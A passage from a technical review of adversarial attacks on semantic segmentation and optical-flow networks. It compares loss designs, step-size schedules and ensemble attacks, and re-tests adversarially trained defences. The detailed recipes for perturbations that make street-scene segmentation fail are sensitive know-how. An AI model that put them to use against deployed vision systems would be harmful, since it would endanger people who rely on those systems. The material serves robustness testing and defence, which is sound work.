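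Song and colleagues tested FCN, PSPNet, DeepLabV1 and DeepLabV3+, each with MobileNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 as the backbone (the underlying classifier). Each of the twelve networks served as both surrogate and victim on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. The attack ran for 10 steps with a budget of 8/255.

The SegTrans paper compares its attack with eight others in twelve settings. The victim models were DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101, attacked using surrogates with ResNet-50, and PSPNet with ResNet-50, attacked using surrogates with MobileNet. The table gives the average drop in mIoU for five of the attacks. TranSegPGD gives pixels different weights to improve transfer, MI-FGSM adds momentum to the gradient steps, and EBAD combines several surrogates. The last column gives the root mean square change, calculated from the paper's image-quality scores.

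| Attack | Average drop in mIoU | Typical change per colour value |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 29.8 points | 3.3/255 |
| TranSegPGD | 32.4 points | 3.3/255 |
| MI-FGSM | 41.8 points | 6.3/255 |
| EBAD | 43.0 points | 3.3/255 |
| SegTrans | 51.6 points | 7.6/255 |

SegTrans beat every other attack in all twelve settings, and its average lead over EBAD was about 8.5 points. But its perturbations were also the largest, using almost all of the permitted change, while PGD used less than half. Some of the gain may therefore come from larger perturbations rather than from the masks. A fair test would give every attack enough steps, or large enough steps, to use all of the permitted change.

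SegTrans was about twice as fast as EBAD. Song and colleagues say its speed is within 6% of PGD's, but in their measurements it processed 18% fewer images per second than PGD on Pascal VOC and 23% fewer on Cityscapes. They also claim a drop of over 50 points in all 288 combinations of surrogate, victim and dataset, but they report drops as small as 24.95 points.

In the full set of results, an attacker gains more from correctly guessing the target's backbone than from guessing its segmentation design. On Pascal VOC, perturbations computed on an FCN with a MobileNet backbone left PSPNet with the same backbone at 0.9% mIoU, but left an FCN with a ResNet-50 backbone at 20.8%. Shared pretrained weights may explain part of this difference, as they may for the 2017 transfer results.

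Even plain PGD can transfer well between convolutional networks. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026), PGD perturbations computed on an FCN reduced the mIoU of seven other convolutional networks on Cityscapes to between 3% and 8%. The mIoU stayed much higher for two transformers, SegFormer (34%) and SETR (42%). PGD's results were weak in the SegTrans comparison, which suggests that transfer depends heavily on the experimental settings.

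Patches show a similar divide. *SwitchPatch* (2025), whose patches can switch between attack goals, reports transfer success rates of 47% to 60% between SegFormer and SETR, but 19% to 39% between either of them and the convolutional DeepLabV3.

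## Attack losses redesigned for many pixels, 2022 to 2026

An attacker with full access to a network does not need a surrogate, but still has to choose a loss to maximise. Early attacks mostly used the average cross-entropy, the same loss that trains the network, but it is a poor measure of how many labels are wrong. From 2022 on, researchers replaced it with losses that put more weight on the pixels the network still classifies correctly, mainly to give testers stronger attacks.

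### Why cross-entropy wastes effort

An untargeted attack has to change each label only once, but the cross-entropy $-\log p$ grows without limit as the probability $p$ of the correct class approaches zero. With two classes, lowering $p$ from 0.95 to 0.45 makes a correct pixel wrong and adds 0.75 to the summed loss. Lowering $p$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 at a pixel that is already wrong adds 4.6 but changes no label.

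The gradient has the same bias. Its size with respect to the correct class's logit is $1-p$, so pixels with true-class probabilities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.01 have gradients of size 0.05, 0.4 and 0.99. The third pixel is already misclassified, yet it can outweigh the other two combined if its gradient changes a colour value in the opposite direction from theirs. Croce and colleagues show that the same bias holds for the gradient over all $K$ logits. Its squared length lies between $\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p)^2$ and $(1-p)^2 + (1-p)$, and both limits rise as $p$ falls.

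This doesn't matter when attacking a classifier, because the attack is finished once the single label has changed. Targeted attacks on segmentation are also less affected, because their gradient is largest at the pixels furthest from their targets.

Most of the newer losses amount to multiplying each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by a weight. PGD uses only the sign of the summed gradient, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

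### SegPGD

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, divide the pixels at every step into a set $C$ that the network labels correctly and a set $W$ that it labels wrongly. With $\ell_i$ as the cross-entropy of pixel $i$, the loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$L_t = \frac{1-\lambda_t}{N}\sum_{i \in C} \ell_i + \frac{\lambda_t}{N}\sum_{i \in W} \ell_i, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{t-1}{2T}.$$

At the first step $\lambda_t$ is zero, so only correctly classified pixels contribute to the loss. Halfway through, a correct pixel has about three times the weight of a wrong one, and by the last step the weights are almost equal. For the three example pixels, the halfway gradients are 0.0375, 0.3 and 0.2475, so the wrong pixel no longer has the largest gradient.

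Gu and colleagues found that ignoring misclassified pixels throughout, as Dense Adversary Generation did in 2017 with its active set, works less well because later steps can accidentally turn ignored pixels back to their correct labels. Constant values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for $\lambda$ also did less damage than the rising schedule. Two curved schedules that also rise from zero to one half worked about as well as the straight line, so the exact shape seems to matter little.

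Gu and colleagues tested SegPGD on PSPNet and DeepLabV3 models, trained normally and adversarially, on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. It lowered mIoU further than PGD in the same number of steps. They explain this with a "convergence analysis", but the argument is informal. It assumes that pixels misclassified on the clean image will stay misclassified after a small step, which makes an advantage at the first step plausible but does not establish one at later steps.

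### CosPGD

The split in SegPGD treats a pixel that is barely correct the same as one that is correct with near certainty. Its weight then jumps when the label changes. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, argue that these jumps make the direction of the steps fluctuate, and that the rising schedule gradually removes the benefit of the split. They replace it with a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct label:

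$$w_i = \frac{p_{y_i,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_{k,i}^2}}$$

If one other class has all the remaining probability at each of the three example pixels, the weights are 1.00, 0.83 and 0.01. The misclassified pixel still counts, but its weight is only 0.01.

The published formula differentiates the cosine along with the rest of the loss, but the weighting works as intended only if the attack treats the cosine as a constant at each step. With two classes, the product of the cosine and the cross-entropy is 0.51 at $p = 0.4$ but only 0.05 at $p = 0.01$. An attack that maximised this product would therefore push a pixel at $p = 0.01$ up towards 0.4.

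With 100 steps and a budget of 8/255 on Pascal VOC, PGD reduced DeepLabV3's mIoU to 6.79%, SegPGD reduced it to 2.69%, and CosPGD reduced it to almost zero. In one example, PGD and SegPGD made the network label nearly the whole image as a class that was present in one part of it. That part therefore kept its correct label, while CosPGD changed it to a different class.

The choice of loss can also affect which network looks more robust. Under SegPGD, PSPNet appeared more robust than DeepLabV3 with three steps but less robust with five or more. Under CosPGD, DeepLabV3 appeared more robust even with three steps.

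### Optical flow and depth

SegPGD depends on whether each output is right or wrong, which limits it to tasks with class labels. Optical flow networks predict how far each pixel moves horizontally and vertically between two video frames, so their errors are a matter of degree.

To extend CosPGD to optical flow, Agnihotri and colleagues apply the softmax function to both the predicted and the target motion and take the cosine between the results. In a targeted attack, each pixel's weight is one minus this cosine, so pixels that already match the target count less. They attacked the RAFT network with a budget of 8/255 and a target of no motion anywhere. In one street scene, the shape of a moving car was still largely visible in the prediction after 5 steps of PGD, and parts of the original prediction, such as a tree trunk, remained after 40. After 40 steps of CosPGD, the trunk had vanished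 and the network no longer distinguished the car from its background. On Sintel, a dataset made from an animated film, CosPGD reduced the average error relative to the target to as little as 1.55 pixels.

The weight formula as it stands has a weakness here because softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. A motion of 10 pixels right and 10 pixels down gives the values 0.5 and 0.5, the same as no motion. In an attack whose target is zero motion, that pixel would get a weight of zero even though its prediction is 14 pixels from the target. The results for RAFT suggest that the weighting still helps on average.

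The problem is more serious for depth estimation and the closely related task of disparity estimation. Networks for these tasks usually predict one number per pixel, and the softmax of a single number is always 1. The cosine is then also 1, so the untargeted attack becomes ordinary PGD and the targeted attack has a loss of zero. Agnihotri and colleagues name disparity as an application, but the attack would need another way of normalising the output.

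### The Jensen-Shannon and masked losses

Croce and colleagues proposed a loss that limits the influence of wrong pixels without any added weight. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Let $e_y$ be the distribution that gives the correct class a probability of 1, and let $m$ be the average of $e_y$ and the prediction $\mathbf{p}$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(\mathbf{p} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(e_y \,\|\, m),$$

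where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. The loss can never exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With respect to the logit of the correct class, its gradient has size

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, p\,(1-p) \log\frac{1+p}{p},$$

which approaches zero as $p$ approaches either 0 or 1 and is largest at about $p = 0.32$. The three example pixels get 0.017, 0.118 and 0.023. The uncertain pixel dominates, but the wrong one still counts slightly more than the confident correct one.

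Croce and colleagues also tested a masked cross-entropy, which drops every misclassified pixel from the loss at each step. This is SegPGD with $\lambda$ fixed at zero, which Gu and colleagues had rejected. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that dropped pixels may switch back and forth, but their masked loss was often the most effective single attack, particularly at larger budgets.

They suggest that the size of the budget explains this. With a large budget, most misclassified pixels end up far from the decision boundary and rarely revert, so ignoring them is safe. With a small budget, many stay close to the boundary, and a loss that still gives them some weight does better. Step size may also matter. Gu and colleagues moved each colour value by about 2.5/255 at every step, whereas Croce and colleagues used a method that can shrink its steps. Smaller steps are less likely to undo earlier progress.

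A second masked loss, the balanced masked loss, is designed to lower mIoU. The IoU of a class cannot exceed the share of its pixels that the network labels correctly, because the union of the predicted and true regions is at least as large as the true region. Lowering this share for every class therefore lowers an upper limit on mIoU. To do this, the balanced masked loss divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels of its class in the training images, so pixels of rarer classes count more.

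The balanced version of the masked loss reduces mIoU more than the plain version but reduces pixel accuracy less. On an adversarially trained Pascal VOC network at 12/255, mIoU fell to 6.7% with the balanced loss and 10.3% with the plain one. Pixel accuracy fell to 36.9% with the balanced loss and 31.5% with the plain one.

### Easy pixels or confident pixels first

All these losses reduce the influence of misclassified pixels, but they don't determine which of the correctly classified pixels an attack should concentrate on. *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) gives more weight to uncertain pixels, because a pixel near the boundary between two classes usually needs a smaller perturbation to change its class. Maag and Fischer tried four measures of uncertainty, which gave similar results, and chose the entropy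 $E_i$ of the predicted probabilities, with a weight of $e^{E_i}$.

This weight is 1 where the network is certain and at most $K$, the number of classes, where all classes are equally likely. It does not depend on whether the pixel is classified correctly. If the remaining probability belongs to one other class, the gradients of the three example pixels become 0.06, 0.78 and 1.05, so the wrong pixel still has a larger gradient than the other two combined.

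Maag and Fischer also tested a cut-off that sets the loss to zero wherever the network predicts a wrong class with a probability of at least 75%. Metzen and colleagues had used the same threshold in 2017 for pixels that had reached their target label. Pixels misclassified with a lower probability stay in the loss, which makes them less likely to revert. The cut-off generally did more damage than the entropy weights, and combining the two did not improve the attack further. The new losses helped PGD most, raising the share of wrong pixels by up to 62.5 percentage points. On Cityscapes, ordinary PGD had tended either to make the network assign one wrong class to an entire image or to change its predictions for only a few pixels.

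They also compared the cut-off with an attack by Wenjie Qu and colleagues that gives more weight to pixels whose labels have a smaller guaranteed margin of safety. With a budget of about 1/255, a PSPNet misclassified 99.69% of pixels under the cut-off and 82.50% under Qu's attack. The cut-off was also faster because it did not calculate the margins.

*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) introduces EroSeg, an attack that also starts with easy pixels. It first selects correctly classified pixels with low confidence, then spreads to more stable ones. Errors at these low-confidence pixels are meant to disrupt the context that supports the rest of the segmentation. EroSeg is designed for generating training images, where an attack has only a few steps. TsallisPGD, also from 2026, works in the opposite order.

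### TsallisPGD

Matyasko and colleagues use a family of losses with an adjustable parameter $q$, called the Tsallis cross-entropy:

$$L_q(p) = \frac{1-p^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary cross-entropy. For any smaller $q$, it cannot exceed $1/(1-q)$. At $q = 0$ it is $1-p$. The sum of $1-p$ over the image is the expected number of errors if each label were drawn at random from the predicted probabilities, which is close to what an untargeted attacker wants to maximise.

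The derivative of $L_q$ with respect to $p$ is $-p^{-q}$, and that of the cross-entropy is $-1/p$, so the Tsallis loss multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by their ratio, $p^{1-q}$. The gradient with respect to the correct class's logit therefore has size $p^{1-q}(1-p)$. At $q = 0$, this size is 0.0475, 0.24 and 0.0099 for the three example pixels.

To find where the gradient is largest, take the logarithm of $p^{1-q}(1-p)$ and set its derivative to zero:

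$$\frac{1-q}{p} - \frac{1}{1-p} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^\star = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

The peak is at $p = 0.75$ for $q = -2$, at $p = 0.5$ for $q = 0$ and at $p = 0.33$ for $q = 0.5$, which is close to the peak of the Jensen-Shannon loss. At $q = 1$ the peak is at $p = 0$. Lowering $q$ reduces the gradient less at confident pixels than at the others. It does not increase the gradient at confident pixels, because the factor $p^{1-q}$ is never greater than 1.

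The next table shows each example pixel's share of the three pixels' total gradient under each loss. Where a loss depends on the other classes, the calculation assumes that one of them has all the remaining probability.

| Loss | Correct, p = 0.95 | Correct, p = 0.6 | Wrong, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3% | 28% | 69% |
| Entropy-weighted | 3% | 41% | 55% |
| SegPGD, halfway | 6% | 51% | 42% |
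| Jensen-Shannon | 11% | 75% | 14% |
| CosPGD | 13% | 85% | 3% |
| Masked | 11% | 89% | 0% |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 16% | 81% | 3% |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 33% | 67% | 0% |

Only a strongly negative $q$ gives a substantial share to the pixel classified correctly with high confidence. Such pixels are the hardest to change, and an attack that gives them a small share may run out of steps before changing them.

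Matyasko and colleagues first tested fixed values of $q$ on adversarially trained networks and found that none was best throughout. On Pascal VOC, the lowest pixel accuracy came from $q = 0.5$ at 4/255, $q = 0$ at 8/255 and $q = -1$ at 12/255, and ADE20K gave the same sequence. This fits the explanation that Croce and colleagues gave for their masked loss, since losses that give less weight to misclassified pixels worked better at larger budgets. Cityscapes did not follow the pattern, as the best values were −2 and −1 at much smaller budgets of 0.25/255 to 1/255.

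TsallisPGD raises $q$ steadily during the attack. Matyasko and colleagues compared six ranges on separate validation images and chose the sweep from −2 to 1, which moves the peak of the gradient from $p = 0.75$ down to zero. The attack focuses first on pixels classified correctly with fairly high confidence, then on uncertain ones, and ends with ordinary cross-entropy. SegPGD also ends close to cross-entropy, because its final weights are nearly equal for all pixels.

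### Step sizes and larger starting budgets

A better loss does not help much if the step size is badly chosen. Steps that are too large make colour values jump back and forth across the best setting, while steps that are too small may not reach it before the iterations run out. Plain PGD leaves the choice to the tester, so when Croce and colleagues used it to test SegPGD and CosPGD, they searched for good step sizes at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated to the others.

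Auto-PGD (APGD), which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced for classifiers in 2020, monitors the loss during the attack and automatically changes the step size when progress stalls. The masked loss is an unreliable measure of progress because it can fall when the attack succeeds on a pixel and that pixel drops out of the loss. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when they compute the gradient, and measure progress with the full cross-entropy.

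Even with APGD, their attacks sometimes got stuck, whichever loss they used. Larger budgets did bring accuracy down to zero, so the gradients evidently pointed in useful directions. They therefore start the attack with a budget larger than the permitted one. With 300 steps and a final budget of 12/255, the attack runs as follows:

1. 90 steps with a budget of 24/255
2. 90 steps with a budget of 18/255
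3. 120 steps with a budget of 12/255.

At each reduction, the attack clips the perturbation to the new budget and continues. For example, if a colour value has risen by 20/255 after the first 90 steps, the attack cuts the rise to 18/255. The final perturbation always stays within the permitted budget, but the larger earlier budgets let the attack search a wider area first.

Croce and colleagues compared this schedule with 300 steps at a constant budget and with three separate runs of 100 steps from random starting points. The schedule gave the lowest accuracy in almost every case, and the improvement was largest at 12/255.

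### Six losses under the same conditions

Matyasko and colleagues compared TsallisPGD with five other attacks, running all six with APGD for 300 steps, with one random start and the larger starting budgets. The table shows their results for a UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone, which Croce and colleagues had adversarially trained on Pascal VOC with a budget of 4/255. On clean images, this network has a pixel accuracy of 92.7% and an mIoU of 75.2%. Lower scores in the table mean a stronger attack.

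| Loss | Accuracy, 4/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | Accuracy, 12/255 | mIoU, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.0% | 77.2% | 53.1% | 23.2% |
| SegPGD | 88.7% | 73.0% | 35.9% | 11.6% |
| CosPGD | 88.8% | 73.1% | 34.6% | 12.6% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7% | 74.0% | 38.4% | 15.2% |
| Masked | 89.2% | 73.8% | 31.5% | 10.1% |
| Tsallis, sweep | 88.7% | 72.8% | 30.7% | 9.7% |

At 12/255, the network still gets more than half of the pixels right under the cross-entropy attack but less than a third under the Tsallis attack, so testing with cross-entropy alone would overestimate its robustness. At 4/255, the budget used in training, all six losses give nearly the same accuracy. The choice of loss matters most when the attack is strong enough to make many pixels wrong but too weak to make nearly all of them wrong. On an ordinarily trained Cityscapes network at 1/255, even cross-entropy left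 only 3.9% of pixels correct, and the other losses left 0.5% or less.

The ranking of the losses changes with the budget. The masked loss is the weakest of the six at 4/255 and the second strongest at 12/255, as Croce and colleagues' explanation would predict. SegPGD drops from second at 8/255 to fourth at 12/255. CosPGD never ranks first on this network, although *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark for segmentation networks and object detectors, describes it as the state of the art for pixel-wise tasks.

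The ranking of the attacks also changes with the network. On an adversarially trained PSPNet for Cityscapes at 1/255, TsallisPGD left 4.1% of pixels correct, more than the masked loss (2.7%), CosPGD (3.0%) and Jensen-Shannon (3.8%).

TsallisPGD had the best average rank over 21 combinations of network and budget. Its average rank for pixel accuracy was 1.38, compared with 2.43 for the masked loss, 2.81 for CosPGD and 5.95 for cross-entropy. It reduced accuracy the most, or tied for the most, in 16 of the 21 combinations, but it never beat the best of the other five attacks by more than 0.8 points of accuracy.

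A lead of 0.8 points in a single run is hard to tell from chance. When Croce and colleagues repeated their masked attack on this network at 12/255 with three random seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.3 points. Matyasko and colleagues ran cross-entropy twice, once in the main comparison and once as the Tsallis loss with $q = 1$. The two runs should be equivalent, but they left accuracies of 53.1% and 52.4%. The sweep's consistently good ranks suggest it is a safe default, but they are weak evidence that it is better than the masked loss at large budgets.

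The optimisation method seems to have mattered more than the differences between the newer losses. In the earlier test by Croce and colleagues, SegPGD and CosPGD used plain PGD without the larger starting budgets. At 12/255, they reduced the network's accuracy to 45.3% and 56.6% respectively. In the 2026 test, on what appears to be the same network, they reduced it to 35.9% and 34.6%. The masked loss used APGD and the larger starting budgets in both tests, and reduced accuracy to 31.5% each time. Its lead over CosPGD therefore shrank from 25.1 points to 3.1 once both attacks ran under the same conditions.

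A difference in the weights may explain part of CosPGD's poor result in the earlier test. Croce and colleagues had to write their own version of the attack, which they describe with a sigmoid in place of the softmax. The sigmoid converts each logit to a number between 0 and 1 separately, so several classes can be close to 1 at once. If two classes have logits of 10 and 5, the weight is 0.71 when the first is correct and 0.70 when the second is, so correctly and wrongly classified pixels count almost equally. With the softmax, the weights would be 1.00 and 0.01.

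The 2026 comparison also leaves out the balanced masked loss, the strongest competitor on mIoU. Croce and colleagues had tested this loss with the same number of steps on three of the same adversarially trained designs, each at three budgets. It produced a lower mIoU than TsallisPGD in seven of the nine cases, including 6.7% against 9.7% on the Pascal VOC network at 12/255. Accounting for how rare each class is can therefore matter more than the latest change to confidence weighting when a tester wants the lowest mIoU.

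## Adversarial training and the re-testing of its claims

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, is the main defence researchers have tried for segmentation networks. The first broad study of it for segmentation, posted in 2020, reported networks that kept much of their accuracy under attack. Stronger tests later reduced those networks' accuracy to almost zero. Some networks trained since then withstand the stronger tests, though mainly on the easier datasets and against smaller perturbations.

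### The cost of making every pixel hold

Each update of adversarial training with a $k$-step attack takes about $k+1$ times as much computation as an ordinary update. A short attack can be enough for classifiers. Croce and colleagues note that 50 epochs (passes over the training images) with a 2-step attack produce a robust ImageNet classifier. But when they trained a segmentation network on Pascal VOC the same way, it classified only 2.6% of pixels correctly under attack with a budget of 4/255, and none at 8/255.

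They attribute this to the harder attack problem. A 2-step attack may change only some of the 223,729 labels in a 473 × 473 training crop. Many of the other pixels are then probably almost as easy to classify as in a clean image, and the network learns little from them. Training for 300 epochs instead of 50 raised accuracy at 4/255 from 2.6% to 86.5%, but took 18 times as much computation as 50 epochs of ordinary training.

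Adversarial training can also make a network less accurate on clean images. To limit this, early work on segmentation filled half of each training batch with clean images, a choice that later proved very important.

### DDC-AT and its three branches

*Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020) introduces DDC-AT, a method meant to further reduce the loss of clean accuracy. It treats pixels differently depending on how easily an attack changes their labels. During training, the network has three branches on a shared backbone. The main and auxiliary branches predict classes, and the mask branch decides which of the two handles each pixel.

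To find the right assignment for a clean image, the trainer attacks it and compares the predicted labels before and after:

$$M_i = \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i(x) \neq \hat{y}_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

If the label of pixel $i$ changes, $M_i$ is 1 and the clean pixel goes to the auxiliary branch. Otherwise, the clean pixel goes to the main branch. All pixels of perturbed images go to the main branch. For example, if an attack changes the label of a pixel at the edge of a pavement from pavement to road, the auxiliary branch trains on the clean version of this pixel and the main branch trains on the perturbed version.

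The mask branch learns to predict $M$ from the image alone. With its prediction $p_i$, which is 0 or 1, the training loss is the average over pixels of

$$(1-p_i)\,\ell_i^{\text{main}} + p_i\,\ell_i^{\text{aux}} + \ell_i^{\text{mask}},$$

where each $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy of one branch. Xu and colleagues reasoned that the main branch would learn more easily without clean pixels close to a decision boundary. As those pixels become more stable in the auxiliary branch, they move to the main one. After training, only the main branch remains, so the finished network is no slower than an ordinary one.

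The share of clean pixels assigned to the auxiliary branch fell towards zero during training, but $M$ depends on the training attack, which had only three steps of 2.55/255 and a budget of 7.65/255. The decline shows only that this short attack had stopped changing labels, and the pixels may still have been close to a decision boundary.

The next table gives the mIoU that Xu and colleagues reported for PSPNet on clean images and under 2 and 6 steps of PGD without a random start. Their baseline, standard adversarial training, also uses batches in which half the images are clean, but it has no extra branches.

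| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, 2 steps | VOC, 6 steps | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, 2 steps | Cityscapes, 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 18.9% | 5.4% | 74.6% | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| Standard adversarial | 74.3% | 68.1% | 27.9% | 69.0% | 46.7% | 25.8% |
| DDC-AT | 76.0% | 75.6% | 33.8% | 71.7% | 50.2% | 28.7% |

DDC-AT seemed to give substantial robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy on VOC. Xu and colleagues also ran attacks of 10 and 20 steps, found that mIoU stayed within 2.5 points of its value at 6 steps, and concluded that long attacks showed the lower limit of each network's performance. But the scores had levelled off for only one attack, which apparently kept its step size at a third of the perturbation budget, probably too large for a long attack.

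Their transfer results also show a sign of gradient masking. After 2 steps on VOC, the white-box attack left DDC-AT's PSPNet with an mIoU of 75.6%, while perturbations computed on DeepLabv3 left it with 61.5%. Arnab and colleagues had found the same sign in networks with conditional random fields. By 6 steps the white-box attack was stronger, leaving an mIoU of 33.8% compared with 46.1% for the transferred attack, so DDC-AT's gradients were a worse guide for short attacks than for longer ones.

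### ALMA prox and the smallest sufficient perturbation

ALMA prox, the minimum-perturbation attack of Rony and colleagues, fixes the damage instead of the budget. Let $c_i(\delta)$ be the score of the correct class at pixel $i$ minus the highest score of any other class, both on the perturbed image. The label is wrong when $c_i$ is negative, so the attacker solves

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(\delta) < 0 \text{ for at least 99\% of pixels},$$

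with all colour values kept in the valid range. For a 1024 × 512 image, this means satisfying about 519,000 constraints with one perturbation.

The attacker could add a fixed penalty for every pixel that is still correct, but a good value is hard to find. A small penalty leaves too many pixels correct, and a large one makes the perturbation bigger than necessary. An augmented Lagrangian instead gives each pixel its own multiplier $\mu_i$ and adjusts it during the attack. In the textbook form, the attacker minimises

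$$\|\delta\|_\infty + \frac{1}{2\rho}\sum_i \Big(\max\big(0,\; \mu_i + \rho\, c_i(\delta)\big)^2 - \mu_i^2\Big)$$

for a positive constant $\rho$, and regularly replaces each $\mu_i$ with $\max(0, \mu_i + \rho\, c_i(\delta))$. This new value is also the weight of $c_i$ in the gradient.

With $\rho = 1$, a pixel that stays correct by a margin of 2 has its multiplier raised from 0 to 2, then 4, then 6. If the larger multiplier then makes the pixel wrong by a margin of 3, the multiplier falls to 3 and then to 0. The attack therefore gives a pixel more weight the longer it stays correct, whereas SegPGD and the other reweighted losses use only the current prediction and the step number. Because the goal is 99% rather than 100%, the attacker can also drop the constraints that are hardest to satisfy.

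The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ needs separate treatment because it depends only on the largest change, so its gradient gives no information about the others. After each gradient step on the constraints, a proximal step reduces the largest changes to a common level. For example, changes of 9, 8 and 3 might become 7, 7 and 3.

Perturbations found this way can be extremely small. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, used ALMA prox to make a normally trained PSPNet mislabel 99.18% of the pixels in one street scene with a perturbation of about 0.28/255.

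ALMA prox is less reliable on networks that resist small perturbations. Croce and colleagues tested it on 160 VOC images, counting it as a failure if it could not make 99% of an image's labels wrong within a given perturbation budget. On an ordinary network, it did about as well as their own attacks. On an adversarially trained one, it failed on 77% of the images at 32/255 with 500 steps, while PGD with their masked loss and automatic step sizes failed on none with 300. A tester who used only ALMA prox would therefore have greatly overestimated that network's robustness. The failure rate doesn't measure partial damage, since an attack that makes 98% of an image's labels wrong still counts as a failure.

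### SEA and the worst case over a dataset

Because different attacks succeed on different images, Croce and colleagues combine three of them in the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). It optimizes the masked, balanced masked and Jensen-Shannon losses for 300 steps each, with the larger starting budgets, and keeps the most damaging results.

For pixel accuracy, the tester only has to pick, for each image, the attack that leaves the fewest correct pixels. All images have the same weight in the average, so the lowest score for each image gives the lowest average. This doesn't work for mIoU, because the benchmark computes it from the pooled pixel counts of all images.

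Suppose a class covers 100 pixels in one image. Attack A leaves 10 of them correct and adds no false pixels of the class, so the IoU is 10/100, or 10%. Attack B leaves 30 correct but adds 100 false pixels elsewhere, so the IoU is 30/200, or 15%. Attack A is better on this image because it lowers the IoU more. If a second image has an overlap of 90 and a union of 100 under both attacks, the IoU over both images is 100/200 = 50% with attack A and 120/300 = 40% with attack B, so attack B is better. If the second image had an overlap of only 10, attack A would be better again, with 10% against 13%.

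The best choice for each image thus depends on the choices for all the others. With three attacks and the 1,449 validation images of VOC, there are about $10^{691}$ combinations, too many to try, so Croce and colleagues use a greedy search. They first use the attack with the lowest overall mIoU for every image, then go through the images in random order and switch an image to another attack if this lowers the overall mIoU. They repeat this until no switch lowers it further, usually after 5 to 10 rounds. The search is fast because it needs only the pixel counts, but it may miss the best combination, so the true worst-case mIoU for the three attacks could be lower.

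Combining attacks makes a moderate difference. On Croce and colleagues' main VOC network at 8/255, the best single attack left 73.9% of pixels correct, and SEA, their combined attack, left 71.7%. Mean IoU was 38.4% under the best single attack and 34.6% under SEA. Increasing the number of steps from 300 to 500 lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points. SEA includes no gradient-free attacks, so they warn that it could overestimate the robustness of a defence that hides its gradients.

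### The collapse of DDC-AT

DDC-AT failed these tests at budgets well below the one used in its training. On VOC, Croce and colleagues found that SEA reduced the pixel accuracy of the DDC-AT PSPNet from 92.8% to 0.2% at 2/255. Even without the new losses, 300 steps of SegPGD at the same budget reduced accuracy to 3.9%, and 300 steps of CosPGD reduced it to 7.1%, so most of the apparent robustness came from testing with too few steps. In the 2026 comparison by Matyasko and colleagues, the masked loss reduced the accuracy of the Cityscapes version from 94.9% to 2.7% at just 1/255.

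Halmosi and Jelasity had reached the same conclusion about the Cityscapes network, partly by attacking its internal features. Their attack pushes the backbone's output towards a random vector while also raising the cross-entropy of the final prediction. They conclude that DDC-AT offers no real robustness and only obfuscates its gradients. The transfer results at 2 steps partly support this, but the gradients must have been of some use, because long attacks on the ordinary output also succeeded.

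In 2024, Halmosi and colleagues extended the re-testing to 22 adversarially trained networks. They ran ten attacks on each: ALMA prox, four attacks from an earlier version of SEA, two settings of Dense Adversary Generation, another minimum-perturbation method, and two attacks of their own that use the Adam optimiser. The table shows the pixel accuracy of PSPNet on clean images and under the most damaging attack for each image, with a budget of 8/255. "Half" and "all" refer to the share of perturbed images in each training batch.

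| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.85% | 0.00% | 93.09% | 0.00% |
| DDC-AT (half) | 91.42% | 0.00% | 92.80% | 0.01% |
| PGD, half | 91.23% | 0.51% | 92.52% | 0.03% |
| SegPGD, half | 88.19% | 0.19% | 91.77% | 0.01% |
| PGD, all | 79.26% | 39.25% | 83.83% | 51.45% |
| SegPGD, all | 79.12% | 46.15% | 83.32% | 69.84% |

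Every network trained with half-clean batches collapsed under attack. Gu and colleagues had reported an mIoU of 17.0% on VOC for a PSPNet trained in this way with 7-step SegPGD, under a 100-step attack. They did not release that network, so Halmosi and colleagues trained their own with the published code. Using minimum-perturbation attacks, Halmosi and colleagues likewise found that DDC-AT and SegPGD training with half-clean batches made networks robust only to perturbations below about 0.5/255, compared with 0.25/255 for ordinary training. Both values are smaller than the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

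It is unclear why half-clean batches fail. Perhaps the network can reach a low average loss by fitting the clean images and the narrow range of perturbations that a short attack produces, much as classifiers trained with FGSM overfit to FGSM. Training only on perturbed images can also fail, as it did for the 2-step, 50-epoch network of Croce and colleagues.

The networks trained only on perturbed images became more robust but performed much worse on clean ones. On VOC, the PGD-trained PSPNet had a clean mIoU of 24.31%, compared with 68.87% after ordinary training. It mostly learned to predict the background. Its accuracy on object pixels was 40.59% on clean images and 8.15% under attack, so the 39.25% in the table comes largely from the background.

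### Starting from a robust classifier

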